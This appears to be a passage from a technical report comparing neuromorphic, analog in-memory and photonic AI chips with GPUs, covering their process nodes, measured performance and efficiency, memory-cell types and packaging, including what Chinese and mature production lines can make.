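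Intel made Loihi 2 on a pre-production version of its Intel 4 process. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip* identifies this as the process formerly called Intel 7 nm, and Loihi 2 as the company's first public chip made with EUV. In its announcement, Intel said that EUV had simplified the layout design rules, which restrict the shapes and spacings a designer may use, and that this had allowed it to develop the chip quickly. Intel didn't say that the chip would have been impossible without EUV.

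*Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip* (Cutress, 2021) reports that Intel's neuromorphic team argued such hardware needs the high density and low static power of leading-edge nodes. But Loihi 2 was also a convenient test chip for a new process. It is small, so a wafer yields many working chips even when flaws are common, and as a research project it had no sales deadline. Cutress had expected Intel 4 to reach about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly three times the density of Loihi 2. SMIC's N+3 process, which uses only immersion DUV, is rated at 113 million. The comparison is rough, because ratings describe densely packed logic and real chips usually fall short of them, but it suggests that a chip much like Loihi 2 may be possible without EUV, though not on a mature line.

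Intel's largest system of these chips, Hala Point, has 1,152 of them and draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel says it can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses a second. If each counts as one multiply-accumulate, which is two operations, that is about 760 TOPS, less than the roughly 1,000 TOPS of a single Huawei Ascend 950DT.

### SpiNNaker2

Dresden University of Technology and the University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker2 for an older process, GlobalFoundries' 22FDX, and added external memory. 22FDX puts planar transistors in a very thin film of silicon above an insulator. An adjustable voltage beneath the film compensates for variations in manufacturing and temperature, so the chip can run reliably at 0.5 volts. At 22 nm, the process is slightly newer than a mature node, but it doesn't need FinFETs or EUV.

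Each of the 152 cores contains a small ARM processor, 128 KB of SRAM and an accelerator that performs 64 8-bit MACs per clock cycle. At 300 MHz, the theoretical peak is 5.8 TOPS, counting each MAC as two operations. Scholze and colleagues measured 4.56 TOPS at 2.2 watts on matrix multiplications from a language model. Halving the clock speed and lowering the voltage reduced this to 2.28 TOPS but improved efficiency from 2.06 to 2.77 TOPS per watt. Both measurements apply only when all the data is already in on-chip SRAM.

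Larger networks need the two LPDDR4 interfaces, which connect the chip to a type of memory common in phones. Each interface supports up to 4 GB, and together they supply 6.4 GB a second. The Ascend 950DT reads its memory about 600 times as fast. Scholze and colleagues also timed whole network layers, including memory transfers, on SpiNNaker2 and on Nvidia's A100 GPU. On the largest matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 took 24.5 milliseconds, mostly for memory transfers, while the A100 took 0.034 milliseconds and used a quarter of the energy. On a small layer with a single input vector, SpiNNaker2 took nine times as long as the A100 but used a twentieth of the energy.

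SpiNNaker2 comes close to passing the complete-system test, since its processor and memory avoid leading-edge fabs, EUV and HBM, but a useful AI system would need a very large number of these chips. The installation in Dresden has about 35,000 chips in eight racks, with 5 million cores in total. At 4.5 TOPS per chip, its combined peak is 157,500 TOPS. Nvidia's H100 has an 8-bit peak of about 1,980 TOPS, so the installation matches about 80 H100s, or about 40 when the H100s can skip zeros, which doubles their peak. It also matches about 160 Ascend 950DTs, a tiny fraction of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Even this peak assumes that every chip works from its own SRAM, and the team is still developing the software to run large jobs across the installation.

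### NorthPole and conventional accelerators

IBM designed NorthPole for ordinary neural networks and used a 12 nm process, which is more advanced than a mature production line can provide. According to Scholze and colleagues, the chip reaches 200 TOPS with 8-bit numbers at 74 watts, over 40 times the speed of SpiNNaker2. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a larger system that runs language models on these chips.

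NorthPole delivers 2.70 TOPS per watt, almost the same as SpiNNaker2's best. Two conventional designs in the same comparison, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and an accelerator from the American firm Groq, deliver 2.68 and 2.73. ARM's Ethos N77, a conventional design for small devices, reaches 5.13. Scholze and colleagues measured only the SpiNNaker2 figures themselves, and the chips were made on different nodes, so small differences mean little. Still, the comparison shows no clear advantage for neuromorphic designs on dense matrix arithmetic.

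### Sparse workloads and language models

Peak TOPS can understate a neuromorphic chip's performance, because a neuromorphic core skips the operations for inactive neurons, while a conventional chip usually still multiplies by their zeros. If only one input in ten is active, the core can compute a layer with a tenth of the operations, so a 4.5 TOPS neuromorphic chip could match a 45 TOPS chip that performs every multiplication. The gain depends on many neurons being inactive and on the routing of the remaining signals adding little overhead.

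Data from cameras and microphones often suits this approach because much of it doesn't change from one moment to the next. Loihi 2 can run networks whose neurons send a message only when their value changes significantly. Intel's simulations suggest that this makes some networks more than 10 times as fast and efficient as on the original Loihi, but the simulations didn't include a comparison with a GPU. On SpiNNaker2, Scholze and colleagues ran a spiking network that recognises hand gestures from a camera that reports only changes. Having each core speed up only when many spikes arrived used 28 percent less energy than running every core at full speed. The network was 92 percent accurate on the chip, compared with 94 percent in the original software.

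Scholze and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model with event-driven neurons used 65 millijoules per inference on SpiNNaker2 and 1.19 joules on an A100 GPU. SpiNNaker2 used about one-eighteenth of the energy but took 8 times as long. Both chips processed one input at a time, so the GPU did not have the batches of requests that keep it busy in a data centre.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, using an adapted model with 370 million parameters. Almost all of the model's weights are in matrices that contain only −c, 0 and c, so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. In place of attention, which compares each new word with all the earlier ones, the model keeps a running summary of fixed size. Each of the model's 24 blocks ran on its own Loihi 2 chip.

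The 24 chips generated 41.5 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and used 405 millijoules per token. Abreu and colleagues had estimated 59 millijoules from tests on a single chip, about a seventh of the measured figure. They expect further work to close much of the gap. A different model with 500 million parameters, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, used about 800 to 1,200 millijoules per token and produced up to 15 tokens a second. It also scored higher, averaging 51 percent on six language tests, compared with about 40 percent for the model on Loihi 2.

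The same 370-million-parameter model used about 10 joules per token on an H100, or 25 times as much as on Loihi 2. Here too the GPU was serving one user. It can do more work in parallel when reading a prompt, because all the words are available at once. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token and Loihi 2 used 3.7. Much of Loihi 2's advantage therefore comes from the GPU being underused, so that advantage would probably shrink or disappear in a busy data centre.

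The test also left out the layers that convert between text and the model's internal numbers. With those included, Abreu and colleagues expect the model to need 31 chips, or about 12 million parameters per chip. At that rate, all of Hala Point could hold about 14 billion parameters. About 35 percent of the weights are zero, which saves energy but not memory. Storing only the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory, because the chip would also have to record their positions.

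Evidence for savings from sparse computation thus extends only to models with up to 370 million parameters, not to models as large as the leading ones, and the largest test used chips made with EUV. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, which may be neuromorphic.

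## How analog in-memory chips are made

Digital neuromorphic chips benefit from newer nodes largely because they hold their weights in SRAM, which shrinks along with the transistors. In an analog in-memory chip, the cell that stores a weight also multiplies by it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader family of analog computers that wire integrators and multipliers together to solve differential equations, but most in-memory chips for AI perform only matrix multiplication. The type of memory cell largely determines which production lines can make an in-memory chip.

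### Multiplying with currents

The array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. In most designs the cell acts as a resistor, and its conductance G (the inverse of resistance) represents the weight. Ohm's law gives the current through each cell, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents in a shared wire add up, so the current in column j is

I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

which is one element of the product of a vector and a matrix.

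Suppose a 2 × 2 array has to multiply the inputs 2 and 1 by a matrix with the weights 2 and 4 in its first column and 6 and 1 in its second. The correct answers are 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 and 2 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 13. Let 0.1 volts represent one unit of input and 5 microsiemens (µS, a measure of conductance) one unit of weight. The inputs become 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the first column's cells 10 and 20 µS, and the second column's cells 30 and 5 µS. The currents are

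I_1 = 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 µA

I_2 = 30 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 6.5 µA

Each 0.5 µA of current represents one unit of the answer, so the analog-to-digital converters at the ends of the columns output 8 and 13. The array does all four multiplications at once, and a 256 × 256 array does 65,536 in one step.

Errors in the cells' conductances cause errors in the answer. If the 30 µS cell has a conductance of only 27 µS, the second current drops to 5.9 µA and the ADC outputs 12 instead of 13. Electrical noise and wire resistance add further errors.

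A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight separate cells for positive and negative values and subtract one current from the other. They can also keep the input voltage constant and vary how long it lasts, in which case the ADC measures the total charge.

Several kinds of cell can serve as the resistor. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists resistive, phase-change, magnetic and ferroelectric memories, among others, and notes that one type of resistive device can replace another in these circuits. The cell's location matters more for manufacturing. A fab first makes the transistors in the silicon and then builds layers of metal wiring above them. It can add memory cells to the wiring layers without changing the transistors much, but memory cells in the silicon have to share the transistors' manufacturing steps.

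### Resistive memory

A resistive memory (RRAM) cell is a thin film of metal oxide between two electrodes, built in the chip's wiring layers. One voltage pulse forms a conductive path through the oxide and another partly breaks it, which changes the cell's conductance. A transistor underneath usually selects the cell.

Foundries sell RRAM mainly as ordinary digital storage. TSMC offered it at 22 nm in 2020, according to eeNews Europe's *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM taking MRAM on to 16nm*. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET* reports that Intel had it ready for production on a 22 nm FinFET process. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) places commercial RRAM products at about 20 nm.

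Analog computing needs cells that can hold intermediate levels as well as on and off. The conductive path is tiny and forms a little differently each time, so the same pulse doesn't always produce the same conductance. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* calls this write noise unavoidable. Engineers reduce it by pulsing a cell, reading it and pulsing again until its conductance is close enough to the target. The cell is also difficult to shrink because its transistor has to withstand the programming voltage, which is generally higher than the operating voltage of modern logic.

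*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) compares two published RRAM chips. A 130 nm chip with analog weights classified 85.7 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a 22 nm chip that uses a separate cell for each bit of a weight reached 92 percent. But to keep its signals clean, the 22 nm chip can activate as few as four rows at a time, and its peak throughput is only 0.034 TOPS, compared with 0.75 for the 130 nm chip. Earlier chips with analog weights, including the 130 nm one, also needed tuning for each network, such as recalibrating the circuits or fine-tuning the weights with the chip in the loop.

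### The Peking University solver

The best-known Chinese result with RRAM is a circuit that solves matrix equations. Given a matrix A and a vector b, it finds the vector x for which Ax = b. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the circuit, which connects an RRAM array to amplifiers in a feedback loop. For a 4 × 4 matrix, it takes about 120 nanoseconds to settle at voltages that represent the solution.

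A foundry made the chips on a commercial 40 nm process, with tantalum oxide cells between the fourth and fifth metal layers. Each cell stores 3 bits as one of eight conductance levels, and the team successfully programmed all 400 cells it tested.

In one example from the Peking University system, a single analog solution was accurate to only about 2.4 bits, an error of 19 percent. The system improved the answer by repeatedly correcting the remaining error. The same method can solve 3.2x = 8 using a rough divider that can only divide by 3. The first estimate is 8 / 3 = 2.667. Multiplying this by 3.2 gives 8.533, which is 0.533 too much. Dividing the excess by 3 and subtracting the result from the first estimate gives 2.489, and one more round gives 2.501, close to the true answer of 2.5. In the Peking University system, the feedback circuit is the rough divider, and a second RRAM chip does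 the accurate multiplication, with each matrix entry split into 3-bit pieces across several arrays. Each round added about 3 bits, and the system reached 24 bits in nine or ten rounds.

The extra precision takes many more operations. Solving one 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers took 288 low-precision matrix-vector multiplications. The largest matrix was 16 × 16, which the team divided into 4 × 4 blocks. A personal computer controlled the equipment, and the feedback circuit was on a printed circuit board.

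According to Peking University (2025), future improvements could make the device 1,000 times as fast as top digital processors such as Nvidia's H100. This figure compares the device with a single core of an H100, which has more than 14,000 cores, so the device would run at about a fifteenth of the speed of the whole GPU. The figure also assumes bigger arrays and faster amplifiers than the team had built. Using measured speeds, Zuo and colleagues project about 10 times the throughput of one core for 128 × 128 matrices, and three to five times the energy efficiency of the digital processors. That is a good result for a small circuit, but the device is far from replacing an H100. It also solves equations, which is more useful for radio signals and certain training methods than for running a trained network, which requires multiplication.

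The Chinese firm Anatrix has since put the solver on a single chip, the AX100. It completed the design for manufacture in October 2026 and says mature processes can produce the chip, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). The chip solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds. In tests with two AI models, Anatrix's method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92 and 56 percent. RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026) reports that the models had 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters and that the chip uses about 80 milliwatts. The method includes a different training algorithm, so the chip may account for only part of the reduction. The models were also thousands of times smaller than large language models.

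### Phase-change memory and Hermes

Phase-change cells also sit in the wiring. IBM's version uses Ge₂Sb₂Te₅, a compound of germanium, antimony and tellurium, which conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. A strong current pulse melts part of the material, which turns to glass if it cools quickly. A weaker pulse lets the crystal grow back. The cell's conductance depends on the size of the glassy region.

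Melting the phase-change material takes a lot of current. The strongest pulses in IBM's Hermes chip are 700 µA, and the transistors below each cell have to carry them, so the cell can't shrink as freely as the logic. Hermes uses eight transistors and four phase-change devices for every weight.

The conductance also drifts after programming, according to the formula

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where t₀ is the time of the first reading and ν is the drift exponent. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a cell loses about 11 percent of its conductance each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. If every cell drifted equally, multiplying all the results by one factor would correct the problem. Each cell drifts at a slightly different rate, however, so some of the error remains and grows over time.

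Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM built the Hermes chip on 14 nm wafers. A foundry made the transistors, and IBM's research line in Albany, New York, added the memory and wiring. The chip has 64 cores, each with a 256 × 256 array of memory cells and 256 analog-to-digital converters. In 63 of the cores, more than 99 percent of the cells could be programmed across the required range.

Hermes has a fast mode and an accurate mode. The fast mode handles positive and negative numbers together and reaches 63.1 TOPS at 9.76 TOPS per watt, with 8-bit inputs and outputs. The accurate mode handles them in four separate steps, which cuts the peak to 16.1 TOPS at 2.48 TOPS per watt. IBM measured all its accuracy results in the accurate mode. Even in that mode, the multiplications were only about as precise as those of a digital chip with 3- to 4-bit weights.

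Such low precision was enough for small networks after special training. An image network with 1.9 million weights classified 92.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.7 percent in software. IBM trained it normally for 300 passes through the data, then for 200 more with random errors added to the weights and results so that it learned to tolerate the chip's errors. IBM didn't have to recalibrate the chip for each network. A captioning network that filled all 64 cores scored about as well as its software version. For these networks, Hermes needed a separate programmable chip to carry data from one layer to the next.

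Hermes's efficiency lead over other hardware depends on the mode in which it runs. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) lists Hermes at 9.76 TOPS per watt and Lightmatter's photonic processor at 0.81, a twelvefold difference. The difference is about threefold when Hermes runs in the mode in which IBM measured its accuracy.

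### Flash

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra, electrically isolated gate. Electrons trapped on this gate change how easily the transistor turns on, and therefore how much current flows at a given voltage. An analog chip can use this current like the current through a resistor. The cell is built in the transistor layer from common materials, mainly silicon and silicon oxide.

Flash is hard to shrink. The oxide around the isolated gate has to hold the charge for years, so it can't become much thinner. A smaller gate also holds fewer electrons, so losing a few matters more. Programming flash takes much higher voltages than logic uses, and flash adds special oxides and high-voltage transistors to the process, according to Weebit Nano's *How does eFlash compare to embedded ReRAM?* Weebit sells a competing memory, but other sources agree on the difficulty. SemiWiki's *32Mb Embedded STT-MRAM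 in ULL 22nm CMOS Achieves 10ns Read Speed* says that flash needs at least 12 extra masks (the templates for printing a chip's layers), compared with two to five for magnetic memory built in the wiring.

At around 28 nm, foundries also replaced the traditional silicon gate with a metal gate and a different insulator, and later moved to FinFETs. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, says flash is challenging to combine with the new gates and even harder to combine with FinFETs. But TechInsights' *Renesas R7F702301BEBBA-C TSMC 28nm eFlash Memory Floorplan Analysis* found flash and the new gates together on one 28 nm chip. According to EEDesignIt's *MRAM*, the industry broadly expects 28 or 22 nm to be flash's last node because of cost, not physics. Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* mentions attempts to reach 16 or 14 nm, but a foundry has little reason to pay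 for them when it can build another type of memory in the chip's wiring layers.

Analog arrays that use flash are therefore made at mature nodes, or at 22 nm at the most advanced. The American firm Mythic made its published chip at 40 nm, with 76 cores and arrays of 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Le Gallo and colleagues list it at 16.6 TOPS and 5.2 TOPS per watt with 8-bit inputs and outputs, but have no CIFAR-10 result for it.

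Mythic's next chips will use a flash cell from Microchip, an American chipmaker. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) says the cell can store up to 8 bits and keep them for ten years. It is available at 40 and 28 nm, with a 22 nm version planned. The ten largest foundries all license the underlying flash technology, so SMIC should be among them. The press release doesn't say which foundries offer the analog version. Mythic has its chips made in the United States and allied countries.

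Each flash cell lasts for about 100,000 write cycles. That is plenty for a model that stays on the chip, but rewriting the array every second would wear it out in about 28 hours. A flash-based chip therefore can't run a model larger than its arrays by constantly loading new weights.

In the press release, the company targets 120 TOPS per watt for the new chips, about 23 times the efficiency of the 40 nm chip and up to 100 times that of GPUs. These figures are not measurements of a finished product. Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that the analog part handles only matrix multiplication, about 95 percent of the work. If that part used a hundredth of a GPU's energy and the other 5 percent used the same energy as before, the whole system would be only about 17 times as efficient. Mythic has therefore partnered with Videantis, a designer of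 digital processors.

SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) reports that Mythic's latest round brought its total funding to over $175 million. There is no evidence yet of large sales. The company is developing a car chip with Honda and expects prototypes to be in test vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s (Mythic, 2026).

### SRAM with capacitors

The fourth type of array stores weights digitally in SRAM and does only the addition in analog form. Each cell multiplies one bit of a weight by one bit of an input and charges a small capacitor if the result is 1. The capacitors then share their charge through a common wire. If three of four capacitors are charged to 0.8 volts and the fourth is empty, the wire settles at 0.6 volts, which an ADC reads as 3. The chip adds the results for different bits according to their place value.

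This avoids drift and write noise in the stored weights. The capacitors can also be very uniform, because their capacitance depends on the shape of the metal. According to Flaherty's *PCIe cards tap analog in-memory compute for low power AI inference*, the capacitors in the EN100 chip from the American firm EnCharge AI consist of the chip's own metal wires. The SRAM is in the transistor layer, the capacitors are in the wiring, and neither needs an unusual material, so a standard logic process at almost any node can produce both. EnCharge AI's *In-Memory Computing (IMC)* mentions five generations of designs at several nodes.

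Le Gallo and colleagues note that SRAM cells are rather large, so existing chips keep most of a network's weights in outside memory. SRAM also loses its contents when the power goes off. Adding up many cells requires a precise analog-to-digital converter (ADC). A column of 1,152 one-bit products has 1,153 possible sums, but an 8-bit ADC can distinguish only 256 levels.

A 16 nm research chip with this type of array reached 11.8 TOPS and 121 TOPS per watt with 4-bit inputs and weights, and classified 91.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Naveen Verma, who worked on that chip at Princeton University, now heads EnCharge. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) reports more than 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts for the company's EN100, or about 24 TOPS per watt, but doesn't state the number format. The EN100 comes on a card with ordinary LPDDR memory. EnCharge hasn't named the process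 node, but a trade press report puts it at 16 nm. Verma cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication alone in published chips, so much of the card's power probably goes to memory, control and data movement. EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025 but by November 2026 had announced no shipments and published no price or benchmarks.

### What newer nodes add

Le Gallo and colleagues' comparison suggests that a newer node alone doesn't make the array more efficient. Number formats show how many bits the inputs, weights and outputs have.

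| Chip | Node | Storage | Number format | Peak TOPS | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRAM, analog weights | 130 nm | RRAM | 4 / analog / 6 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Phase-change, one bit per device | 40 nm | Phase-change | 8 / 8 / 19 | 0.48 | 20.5 |
| Mythic | 40 nm | Flash | 8 / analog / 8 | 16.6 | 5.2 |
| RRAM, one bit per device | 22 nm | RRAM | 8 / 8 / 14 | 0.034 | 15.6 |
| Princeton | 16 nm | SRAM and capacitors | 4 / 4 / 8 | 11.8 | 121 |
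| Hermes, accurate mode | 14 nm | Phase-change | 8 / analog / 8 | 16.1 | 2.48 |
| Hermes, fast mode | 14 nm | Phase-change | 8 / analog / 8 | 63.1 | 9.76 |

The 130 nm RRAM chip is more efficient than Hermes in either mode, though at lower precision. Mythic's 40 nm chip matches the peak speed of Hermes's accurate mode at about twice the efficiency. The most efficient chip is made at 16 nm, but it also uses 4-bit numbers and a different kind of cell, so the table doesn't show how much of its efficiency comes from the node.

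A newer node helps mostly with the circuits around the array. Hermes has 16,384 ADCs, one for every row of every array, while other chips often share one ADC among several columns. Its ADCs work largely by counting pulses, using digital circuits that shrink well. The chip also needs digital processors for the steps between matrix multiplications. To fit in more weights, Le Gallo and colleagues suggest either placing the phase-change devices closer together and nearer the transistors or stacking layers of memory. Both would require changes to the wiring layers, so a finer transistor node alone wouldn't be enough.

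Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that TetraMem, an American RRAM firm, completed the design of its 12 nm MLX300 in October 2026, after its 22 nm predecessor passed testing. The new chip combines RRAM arrays with a digital vector processor and holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. TetraMem is aiming for more than 50 to 80 TOPS per watt on audio, vision and small language models. Foundries make RRAM cells at 40 nm, but the MLX300 needs FinFETs, so a mature line couldn't make it without a redesign.

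## How the finished chips are packaged

Analog in-memory chips such as Hermes hold the memory array, the converters and some digital circuits on one piece of silicon. Makers of most photonic processors produce the optics and the control electronics on different wafers, then join the two chips with thousands of electrical connections. Packaging, which means joining finished chips and connecting them to a circuit board, is therefore a large part of making a photonic processor. *Advances in waveguide to waveguide couplers for 3D integrated photonic packaging* (Weninger, Serna and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that packaging, assembly and testing make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a photonic chip, compared with about 20 percent for an electronic one. Being able to make the optics in an old fab is less of an advantage if the package needs the same scarce packaging lines as Nvidia's GPUs.

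### Why the two chips have to be close together

A photonic array with n rows and n columns has n² modulators, but its edge grows only in proportion to n, so as arrays get larger, the edge soon has too little room for the wires. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) describes this problem in chips that control laser light for quantum computers, and proposes giving every modulator its own driver on a second chip placed directly against the first.

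The oldest way to connect a chip is wire bonding, in which a machine attaches fine metal wires to pads on the chip, usually along its edge. According to Weninger and colleagues, the wires can be 35 µm apart, and attaching each one takes about a tenth of a second. At that spacing, a 64 × 64 array with one wire for each of its 4,096 modulators would need about 143 mm of edge, or a chip 36 mm on each side. The chip's area would be about 1,300 mm², well above the roughly 850 mm² that a lithography machine can expose at once.

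Wire bonding is good enough for small laboratory devices. The chip in *A photonic integrated processor for multiple parallel computational tasks* (2025) has 32 interferometers with two electrodes each, and gold wires connect each electrode to a circuit board.

Long connections also degrade the signals. A longer wire has more capacitance, which the driver has to charge whenever the voltage changes. This takes time and uses energy in proportion to the capacitance. The detectors produce weak currents, and extra capacitance makes the amplifiers that read them slower or noisier. Even a small disturbance changes the value an analog signal carries, whereas a digital receiver can ignore it because the receiver only has to tell a 0 from a 1.

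### Ways of connecting chips

Flip-chip bonding turns a chip face down and joins it to another surface through small metal bumps. The bumps can cover the whole chip, so the number of connections grows with the chip's area. The densities below follow from the spacings that Weninger and colleagues give.

| Method | Spacing | Connections that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Wire bonding | 35 µm along the edge | about 29 per mm of edge |
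| Flip-chip, solder bumps | over 100 µm | under 100 per mm² |
| Flip-chip, copper pillars | under 20 µm | over 2,500 per mm² |
| Hybrid bonding | under 10 µm | over 10,000 per mm² |
| Optical fibres | 127 µm along the edge | about 8 per mm of edge |

Solder bumps 100 µm apart take up 41 mm² for 4,096 connections, while copper pillars 20 µm apart take up less than 2 mm².

Through-silicon vias (TSVs) are copper connections that carry signals and power vertically through a chip or an interposer (the wiring slab under a GPU and its memory) to whatever lies beneath. Hybrid bonding joins two surfaces without solder. The manufacturer polishes the surfaces, each made of copper pads and insulator, until they are extremely flat, activates them with plasma and presses them together, so that copper bonds to copper and insulator to insulator.

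Optical connections to a chip are harder to make than electrical ones. Usually, a machine attaches the fibres to one chip at a time. It shines light through a row of fibres, moves them until the most light gets through, and glues them in place while correcting for the glue's shrinkage. A photonic processor that encodes its inputs on the chip may need only a few fibres to bring in laser light, so attaching fibres adds more to its cost than to the difficulty of making a large array.

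Manufacturers can also attach the laser directly by flip-chip bonding. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) calls the method highly mature but says it has trouble aligning chips to within 1 µm, as grating couplers typically require. Manufacturers can instead put the chips in place and then print a polymer waveguide between them, shaped to fit their actual positions. Better placement machines may also solve the problem. According to Weninger and colleagues, the most accurate machines align chips to within 0.3 µm and handle about 2,000 an hour.

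Packaging is less advanced for lithium niobate than for silicon. *Multi-channel high-speed flip-chip packaging platform for thin-film lithium niobate photonic circuits* (2026) reports flip-chip bonding of an optical chip to a circuit board and leaves the driver chip and the fibres to later work.

### Two photonic processors and a neuromorphic wafer

In Lightelligence's PACE, flip-chip bonding joins the photonic chip to the control chip. According to Lightelligence, microbumps carry currents from the detectors to amplifiers and converters on the control chip. Liu and colleagues call this 2.5D packaging and say the short connections keep capacitance low and allow the array to grow.

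Lightelligence's next card has over 40,000 photonic devices and uses 3D packaging with through-silicon vias (TSVs). The company's *PACE 2* lists a peak of 32 TOPS for the photonic chip, which takes 4-bit inputs, and another 32 TOPS for a digital accelerator on the electronic chip. So the optics at most double the card's peak speed, and they require a second chip and a more complicated package.

Four of the six chips in Lightmatter's processor are photonic cores, and the other two are control chips with about 25 billion transistors each. Lightmatter stacks the cores and control chips vertically. Each core has about 250,000 photonic elements, so wiring them from the chip's edge would be unworkable, even if many elements shared a connection.

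DarwinWafer's Darwin3 chips are digital and work on their own, but they are packaged together because signals between separately packaged chips are much slower and take more energy than signals within a chip. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe mounting 64 of the 22 nm chips on a silicon interposer 300 mm across, the size of a whole wafer. Together the chips hold 150 million neurons and 6.4 billion synapses.

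The interposer was difficult to make. Lithography machines expose a wafer one small field at a time, so the wiring has to join up exactly from one field to the next. The finished assembly also warps after soldering, because silicon and the packaging materials expand by different amounts when heated. The team added blank pieces of silicon around the edge to resist the warping. It then soldered small circuit boards to the back of the interposer and clamped the assembly onto spring-loaded pins, which make up for unevenness. The wafer can be removed for repairs.

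At about 100 watts, the hottest chip reached only 36 °C. Zhu and colleagues report a peak of 64 trillion synaptic operations a second and an average energy of 4.9 picojoules per operation. At that energy, running at peak speed would draw about 314 watts, so the speed and power figures probably come from different workloads. Half the wafer was enough to simulate a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons, although the simulated pattern of connections matched the real one only moderately well. The team didn't run a language model.

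### Competition with GPUs

GPUs with HBM also need many such connections. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a Samsung HBM4 stack with 12 memory dies, 2,048 data pins and a bandwidth of 3.3 trillion bytes a second. A GPU with eight such stacks would have 16,384 data lines, as many as there are weights in a 128 × 128 photonic array.

The GPU's package is harder to build than PACE's in most respects. It needs a large interposer, and TSVs to connect all the dies in each memory stack. The bottom die in each HBM4 stack is a logic die, which Samsung makes on a 4 nm-class process and TSMC makes for SK Hynix at 12 nm. PACE needs only two chips joined face to face, and if a bond fails, the lost silicon is worth much less.

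How much photonic processors compete with GPUs for packaging depends on how the chips are connected. Ordinary solder bumps tolerate placement errors of 10 to 20 µm, and Weninger and colleagues say standard machines can place 18,000 chips an hour. Many packaging companies offer this kind of assembly, so a photonic firm wouldn't have to wait behind Nvidia for capacity. Finer bumps require machines that press and heat chips one by one, accurate to about 3 µm, which memory makers also use to stack HBM. A wafer-sized interposer like DarwinWafer's draws on the same skills as CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins Nvidia's GPUs to their memory. Liu and colleagues expect photonic processors to adopt TSVs and hybrid bonding as they grow, which would make them compete more directly with GPUs and stacked memory for packaging.

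Attaching fibres to photonic chips is a separate business from packaging GPUs, and the two hardly compete today. That may change because Nvidia and Broadcom are developing optical links that sit inside the package.

Photonic companies outside China have several possible suppliers. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* describes partnerships formed in 2024 with GlobalFoundries and Amkor, a large American packaging company, as a path to high-volume manufacturing. The partnerships are better evidence of such a path for its optical links, now its main business, than for its processor. Intel offers its hybrid bonding, Foveros Direct 3D, only for chips made on its own processes (Intel, 2025), so a company whose optics come from GlobalFoundries cannot use it. Taiwan's PSMC, which specialises in older nodes, is developing wafer-to-wafer bonding with spacings below 3 µm. Synopsys' *Upgrading 3DIC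 Packaging for Faster AI Inference with PSMC* says the existing silicon supply chain is sufficient for this bonding.

Large Chinese packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, can do ordinary flip-chip work. YMTC, China's main producer of flash storage, has used hybrid bonding in its memory chips for years. The 2026 evidence for finer work comes mostly from chip designers' announcements. *Huawei Reveals Hybrid Bonding Process For The Kirin 2026's 3D Stacking Design* (Sohail, 2026) describes a Huawei paper on stacking a phone processor. Shanghai's Guangyu Xinchen says its stacked processors for small AI devices have gone from testing to mass-production deployment (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). These announcements suggest that Chinese companies have the skill, but they are weak evidence of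 how many chips they can bond or at what yield. The announcements also concern digital chips, which would compete with photonic ones for the same bonding machines.

### Stacking ordinary memory on digital chips

The most ambitious Chinese plan for hybrid bonding is for conventional digital chips. On 25 November 2025, Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed bonding 18 nm DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, directly to 14 nm digital logic. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* gives an English version of his speech. He said such a chip could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs and that, in a very large computing centre, it would use 85 percent less energy and cost 57 percent as much as conventional hardware. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wei described the supply chain as fully domestic.

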